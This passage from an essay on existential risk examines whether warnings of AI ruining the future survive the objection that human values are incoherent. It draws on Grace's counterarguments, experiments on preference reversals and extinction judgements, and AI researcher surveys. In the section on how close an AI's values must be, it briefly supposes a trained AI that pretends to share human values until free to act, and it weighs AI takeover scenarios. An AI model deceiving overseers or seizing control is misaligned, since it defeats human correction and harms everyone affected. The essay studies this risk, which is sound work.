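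The incoherence objection doesn't refute this argument, because disagreement between people is one of its premises. Arrow's theorem isn't a problem either, since the argument only requires counting how many people would call the result a catastrophe by their own values, not combining their rankings into one. But each person's values have to be definite enough to settle whether the result is a catastrophe. If the Christian could have become a utilitarian by reading the same books in a different order, it is less clear that the utilitarian's future is a catastrophe by the Christian's values.

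AI Impacts lists the counterargument that all humans might substantially agree after enough reflection. Such agreement would ease worries about the utilitarian or the Christian. It would also give "human values" a definite meaning, which would weaken the incoherence objection to the warning that misaligned AI may ruin the future by human standards. The warnings about other people's values and about misaligned AI are therefore unlikely to fail for the same reason, unless even one person's values turn out to be too unsettled for any outcome to count as bad.

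The argument also depends on one party gaining all the power. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy both, until there isn't enough energy for both projects. If many groups kept some power, the utilitarian and the Christian might each settle for a share, and most people might lose much less than the argument suggests.

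Whether this weakens the claim that AI may ruin the future without killing everyone depends largely on what one compares an AI takeover with. Suppose Ines thinks a future shaped by her own values would be worth 100, a future shaped by anybody else's would be worth 5, and extinction would be worth 0. She gives her values a one in ten chance of prevailing, so the expected value of the future is 14.5. If an AI with roughly human values takes over and creates a future worth 5, she loses 9.5, about 66% of what extinction would cost her. By Greaves's inequality with α at 90%, the takeover is not an existential catastrophe. If the comparison is instead with the best possible future, as in Bostrom's flawed realisation, the takeover is a catastrophe, but so is nearly every future that other humans would choose.

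So differences between people's values make it harder to argue that control by AI would be much worse than control by other people. They also give people reason to fear futures in which AI does exactly what its owners want.

### How close an AI's values would have to be

Grace argues along similar lines in her earlier counterarguments. She thinks the region of human values sits inside a larger one, where agents have worse goals but incentives can keep them in line, as they do with most evil people now. She expects this larger region to shrink as machines become more capable.

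She uses *d* for the distance between the values people try to teach an AI and the values it learns. The limited number of training examples increases *d*. Training might also produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the right values until it is free to act on its own, in which case *d* could be enormous. If developers avoid that, she thinks *d* could plausibly be very small, since people probably also learn their values partly from examples, and developers can give a machine more of them.

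Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, because leaving out just one of the things humans care about, such as avoiding boredom, might produce a universe that repeats the same perfect moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in this way too, since a face without a nose looks dreadful, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. Children make that mistake when drawing from memory, and someone listing human values from memory might too. A machine that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong.

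How much this reassures us depends on how we measure a future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument might multiply together scores for the five features of a good future discussed earlier, such as freedom and the treatment of animals. If an AI achieves 95% on all five, the future is worth 77% of the best one when the scores are multiplied and 95% when they are averaged. If it achieves 100% on four and 0% on the fifth, the future is worth nothing when the scores are multiplied and 80% when they are averaged. Someone who multiplies therefore has good reason to fear an AI that gets one feature completely wrong, while someone who averages has much less, and neither has much reason to fear small errors in every feature.

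The variance argument gives a reason to doubt the comparison with faces, though. An image generator learns from ordinary faces and draws more ordinary faces, but a very powerful AI would learn values from ordinary human situations and apply them to a world unlike any humans have known. If the utilitarian and the Christian can agree about poverty and disagree about the galaxy, an AI could learn to agree with us about everything in its training and still want something appalling once it had the power. In 2022 Grace mainly had the opposite worry, writing that she couldn't describe a slight difference in values that would be disastrous. The 2024 page of which she is the primary author comes close to describing one.

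Grace has other objections that don't concern value. She points out that the case for expecting doom from AI would apply almost word for word to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from ours and are far more capable than any individual. Corporations cause real problems without threatening our existence, so the argument has to explain what makes AI different. Svarc makes a similar point about nation-states, which favour some humans over others and come into serious conflict, though it doesn't follow that they will destroy humanity. These comparisons mostly affect Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

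Together, her counterarguments and the variance argument imply that a future under AI control might be better than people fear, and a future under other humans might be worse. That weakens the claim that a takeover by slightly misaligned machines would ruin everything. It doesn't apply to machines whose values are far outside the human range, and a deceptive system could turn out to have such values.

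### The claims that survive the objection

The strongest non-extinction claim to survive the incoherence objection is that AI may make possible a permanent regime, run by machines or a few people, that keeps nearly everyone in misery. Utilitarians and Christians would both condemn it, as would people who don't know which future they would like best. The claim doesn't depend on any idea of humanity's potential. The forecast is the difficult part, because anyone who makes it has to explain why no later generation, rival power or technical failure would ever end the regime.

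Carlsmith's claim that losing control would very probably be an existential catastrophe is more open to objection. People who put great weight on humans governing themselves can accept it as it stands. Others need to know what AI would do after taking control. Most of them would probably accept his 95% estimate too if he showed that almost any AI that seized power would kill people, make them miserable or use the world for ends that no human values. He gives some reasons to expect bad outcomes, but he doesn't show this.

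The weakest claim is that AI may leave people safe, prosperous and free in their daily lives and still cost humanity most of its potential. This claim fails if the writer doesn't say what potential is, because Asha would consider such a future a disaster and Ben would consider it pleasant, though both understand the words. The writer can rescue the claim by adding a condition, such as that the value of the future grows with the number of happy lives in it. The objection then no longer applies, but Ben can agree with the conditional claim without accepting the condition, and so remain unworried.

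## Experiments and surveys on how people judge extinction and ruined futures

The premise that human values are incoherent is partly a claim about psychology, and psychologists have tested claims like it since the 1960s. But someone who gives two conflicting answers may not have conflicting values. She may have answered carelessly or followed a hint in the wording. Experimenters can average out careless errors by asking again. Dependence on wording is more serious, because there may be no neutral wording that would reveal what she really thinks.

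### Circles and reversals

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to get people to choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble had slightly better odds than the one before it and a prize 25 cents smaller. Students saw the prizes as numbers but the odds only as shaded slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates, picked eight whose first answers suggested that they might choose in a circle, and offered them every pair 20 times. Most of the eight tended to take the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better odds when the gambles came from opposite ends of the range.

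That looks like the flat-hunter's problem, but wavering could also explain it. Suppose a student switches, with equal frequency, between the rankings of Ana, Bashir and Carla. Her ranking is consistent on any one occasion, but over many trials she will still choose the galaxy over the Earth, the Earth over the machines, and the machines over the galaxy, each two times in three.

Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three links in that circle, so if a student is only wavering between rankings, the frequencies of the three choices can't add up to more than 200%. A student who chose each link 90% of the time would total 270%, so wavering couldn't explain the result and the student would be choosing in a circle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) applied this kind of test to Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. Although the experiments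 were designed to produce circles, many of the results were compatible with people wavering between consistent rankings.

Shifting rankings still count as incoherent values under the definition used here, but they are a much smaller problem than circular ones because each can serve as an admissible standard. If a person wavers between three rankings that all put permanent tyranny last, her wavering never changes that judgment.

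*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, reported a more persistent inconsistency. One of their gambles gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and another gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average. In the main experiment, 173 students chose between pairs like this one and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier gamble in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Economists who suspected a flaw in the experiment repeated it with real money, and the reversals persisted.

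Careless errors would go in both directions, but these went overwhelmingly one way. People probably start from the size of the prize when they set a price, and look at the odds when they choose. This is a problem for applying Greaves's inequality, which requires knowing how large one loss is compared with another. An evaluator could measure that with gambles, as described earlier, or ask people to rate how bad each future is. Since choosing and pricing gave conflicting answers for bets with prizes of $4 and $16, gambles and ratings may well give conflicting answers about the contented valley.

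### Where people put extinction

Judgements that only rank outcomes hold up better. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's comparison of peace and two wars. They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of humanity, and one that immediately kills everyone. In a British sample, 213 of the 257 people who saw this plain version (83%) ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. So did 144 of 164 people in an American sample (88%), but only 65 of 99 Oxford students (66%). Some of those who answered differently may have thought that survivors of a near-extinction would have such terrible lives that it would be better if nobody survived.

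People can rank extinction as worse than near-extinction without thinking it is bad. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether extinction would be "bad" or "not bad", and 78% chose "bad". Coleman, Caviola and colleagues also offered "neither good nor bad" in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), and about a quarter of people chose it. In that study, 69% and 66% of two American samples and 70% of a Chinese sample thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, while between 6% and 9% thought it would be good.

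The Chinese and American figures are very close, which suggests that the majority view isn't peculiar to one culture, although the samples were small (143 people in China, 185 and 251 in the United States) and came from online panels. But a quarter to a third of respondents didn't share that view, so it isn't a universal standard. Some philosophers also hold versions of the minority views, as the earlier discussion of equivalence and pro-extinctionist theories showed.

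Most participants assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused a great deal of suffering. They considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both were bad.

### How much worse than near-extinction

Schubert and colleagues mainly wanted to know which difference people thought was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. They put this question to everyone who had given the expected ranking. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater. The experimenters also wrote four other versions, in which they replaced humans with zebras, had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them, reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, or told them that any surviving humanity would go on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

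The table gives the percentage who agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction was the greater one. The last column comes from 71 people recruited through effective altruism networks who named existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
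| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The rise from 23% to 77% is compatible with people having a settled view, because the utopian version changes the facts. Someone with perfectly consistent values should consider extinction a greater loss if the future it prevents is wonderful. In the first study, people who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51), as we would expect if their values were consistent.

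The reminder is a better test because it told people almost nothing new. People already know that an extinct humanity has no future, yet mentioning it roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term, and suggest that more careful reflection might lead more people to find extinction uniquely bad. In support, they report that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold that view. But the reminder also told people what to reflect on. The experimenters didn't test a reminder to picture the families of the dead, which might have moved people the other way.

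Each participant saw only one version, so the experiment shows that answers depend on the question but not that any individual holds incompatible views. Some of the variation is also chance; the American sterilisation result, for example, did not differ significantly from the plain version (p = 0.059).

If the loss from 80% of people dying is greater than the further loss from the rest dying, it is more than half of the total loss from extinction. By Greaves's inequality with α at 50%, it is then an existential catastrophe, even if humanity recovers completely. In the plain version, about three quarters of the British participants who answered the question, and four fifths of the Americans, gave an answer that implies this. A definition based on lost potential is supposed to distinguish between disasters that humanity can recover from and disasters that it can't. If V came from the public's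 unprompted judgements, the definition might put both in the same category.

### Reasons, odds and priorities

The reasons people endorse seem to fit Parfit's view better than their comparisons do. Coleman and colleagues listed possible reasons why extinction would be bad, and people most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those dying. The first two concern more than the deaths themselves. People may accept such reasons when they see them in a list but not think of them when they compare death tolls.

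In one of Coleman and colleagues' studies, some individuals did give conflicting answers. Of the 185 American participants, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Participants also estimated how likely extinction was and how likely it would have to be for reducing the risk to deserve that priority. For 71.4% of them, the required likelihood was higher than their estimate, which implies that reducing the risk shouldn't be the top priority. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so at least 34% of the sample must have contradicted themselves.

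I don't think that is strong evidence of incoherent values, since people can agree with a stirring statement without giving anything up. A different sample of 251 Americans ranked extinction sixth on average among eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median likelihood they required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five current issues, their answers did not differ from the control group's. In another experiment, with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected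 value also had no effect on priorities, though it lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%.

People's priorities resisted argument within each experiment, which might suggest firm values, but they can still depend on how the experiment is set up. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the control group averaged +0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other. The experiments used different samples and put the preceding questions in a different order, so nobody can say which figure is closer to what Americans think.

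### How happy a world has to be

Claims about non-extinction catastrophes rely on judgements about worlds that still have people in them. Neither team asked about a permanent tyranny or a reserve of contented people, and Coleman and colleagues list comparing extinction with other catastrophic risks as future research. The nearest evidence is in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 people on how they weigh the welfare of whole populations.

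In the first study, of 474 Americans, one group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, they thought about 75% would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. The other group, who imagined lives divided between the two states, gave almost the same figure. This could mean that people give suffering more weight than happiness, or that they think torture is further below neutral than falling in love is above it.

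To try to settle this, the next experiment used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss). Four groups, 356 people in all, considered worlds where the happiness was either mild (+1) or extreme (+100) and the suffering either mild (−1) or extreme (−100). For comparison, the last column gives the percentage at which total welfare would be zero.

| World | Happy people required, on average | Needed for total welfare of zero |
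|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72% | 50% |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 99% |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 65% | 50% |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1% |

If people were adding up welfare and giving suffering some extra weight, one weight should fit all four rows. Taken at face value, the averages imply that suffering counts about two and a half times as much as happiness in the first row, a twentieth as much in the second, and 160 times as much in the last. The answers change with intensity in the expected direction, but far less than the scale requires.

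The participants could still be coherent if they believed that no world is worth having when the miserable outnumber the happy, however mild the misery. More probably, they treated "extremely" and "mildly" as rough descriptions and ignored the numbers. Either way, their answers can't support a calculation like Bostrom's hundred million lives, which multiplies welfare by numbers of people. In an older study that Caviola and colleagues cite, people offered roughly the same amount of money to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

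A shift from judging to acting seems to change the answer much more. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people on average wanted three happy lives for every unhappy one to consider a world worth having, but about 100 before they would press a button to create a new world. The Center argues for giving priority to preventing suffering, so it has a reason to emphasise the higher number. A plausible explanation for the gap is that pressing the button would make people responsible for the unhappy lives, and many people think causing harm is worse than failing to produce a benefit. V ranks outcomes, so only the lower ratio is relevant to it.

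In later experiments in the series, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, contrary to Narveson's view that making happy people is neutral. Stijn Bruers, one of the evaluators in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in this result, because he expects such judgements to depend on what other populations people could choose. For instance, people might refuse to count extra happy lives if that let them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

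Participants also cared about both a population's total welfare and its average welfare, which can conflict. They even preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world if the newcomers were slightly less miserable and so raised the average. Arrhenius's condition against sadism is meant to rule out judgements much like this one. When Caviola and colleagues prompted people to reflect, the preference for the better total grew stronger. This is the best evidence in these studies that some ordinary judgements about populations are mistaken by the standards of the people who make them.

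The public seems split on the comfortable world that never expands. Caviola and colleagues report a study by the economist Dean Spears in which 46% of people thought a larger population was better than a smaller one when everyone's lives were excellent, and only 35% thought so when lives were merely good. Asha would be in the minority both times. However, some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, a worry that wouldn't apply to people living around other stars.

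These results suggest that judgements of extinction are steadier only in that most people in both Britain and the United States rank it last, whether the victims are humans or zebras. When people are asked how large the loss is, their answers about extinction shift as much as their answers about mixed worlds. Nobody has asked people to rank flawed futures in the same simple way, so most people might rank a permanent tyranny below a free society just as reliably as they rank extinction below survival.

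### AI researchers and a question with two halves

Wording also affects how experts answer questions about AI. AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace has led a series of surveys, asked researchers for predictions about AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and kept nearly all the questions the same each time, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. Its best-known question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

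AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2024 paper on the survey, compares them.

| What causes the outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause the outcome, so the outcome in the second row can't be more probable than the one in the first. The researchers still gave it higher figures, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. But the means differ by only about three percentage points. Medians exaggerate such gaps because people favour round numbers, so the middle answer tends to jump from 5% to 10%.

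In a separate question, researchers divided 100% between possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. 38% of researchers gave the worst category at least 10%, compared with 41% to 51% for the three versions in the table. AI Impacts, in a post that DailyAI quotes, called the answers to the four questions consistent. That is fair if the aim is to show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the answers are less useful for finding out which danger they have in mind.

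The 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, gave similar results. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general question. The mean across all three versions, with 1,489 answers, was 18.2%. About half (51%) of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The median had doubled since 2023, while the mean had risen by about two points. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

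All three versions of the question ask about extinction and disempowerment together, which matters for the incoherence objection. They vary the cause and the deadline but never separate the two outcomes. The word "similarly" also leaves respondents to decide which kinds of disempowerment are as permanent and severe as extinction. Two respondents, Asha and Ben, could agree about what AI will do and still answer 45% and 5% because they disagree about which outcomes count. The average doesn't show how much of the spread between researchers comes from disagreements of this kind.

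Wording has large effects even on answers to descriptive questions, where values play no part. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so gaps of 69 and 56 years are hard to explain as considered opinions. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself finds the size of the gap unclear, and that differences in definition and wording may explain part of it.

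Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that framing questions around extinction inherently promotes a particular picture of AI. There is some evidence of such an effect in a different study, mentioned in Portfolio, of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two results are compatible, since someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else from day to day.

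Who answers matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience of a Harvard event a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and more than two years had passed since the 2023 survey, so the figure is little evidence of what the public thinks. It does show that nearly the same question can get very different answers.

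### Counting the dead

Some forecasters avoid the problem by defining outcomes in numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022. Its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The Institute still uses a similar threshold. Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring 2026 the Institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to cause a disaster that killed at least 10% of the world's population.

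People can apply these definitions without a theory of humanity's potential. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups were forecasting the same population count, so the eightfold gap must come from different expectations about AI or different ways of estimating small probabilities, not from disagreement about which futures are good.

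Some estimates of catastrophic risk use a threshold for catastrophe that is too low to be relevant to existential risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Covid-19 passed both thresholds, and a single hurricane can pass the second.

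Even the Institute's much higher thresholds classify some futures oddly.

| Future | Catastrophe (over 10% killed within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 left) |
|---|---|---|
| A war kills a billion people, and the world recovers | Yes | No |
| AI kills all but a few million, whom it keeps contented | Yes | No |
| AI takes control without killing anyone | No | No |
| A permanent tyranny keeps everyone alive and miserable | No | No |
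| AI persuades people to stop having children | No | Yes, eventually |
| AI kills everyone and creates flourishing successors | Yes | Yes |

The war and the contented reserve fall in the same category, though only one of them ends humanity's control over its future. The tyranny isn't counted at all, even though it is the non-extinction outcome that people with different values would most readily agree to condemn. The extinction threshold can also be too inclusive. If the Toba eruption left only a thousand breeding pairs, the human population may have fallen below 5,000, and our ancestors would have counted as extinct.

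The gaps exist because forecasters need questions that somebody can settle afterwards, and a headcount is much easier to check than a loss of control. A question about permanent tyranny would need a rule for recognising tyranny, and even with a good rule, nobody could confirm that the regime was permanent while it lasted.
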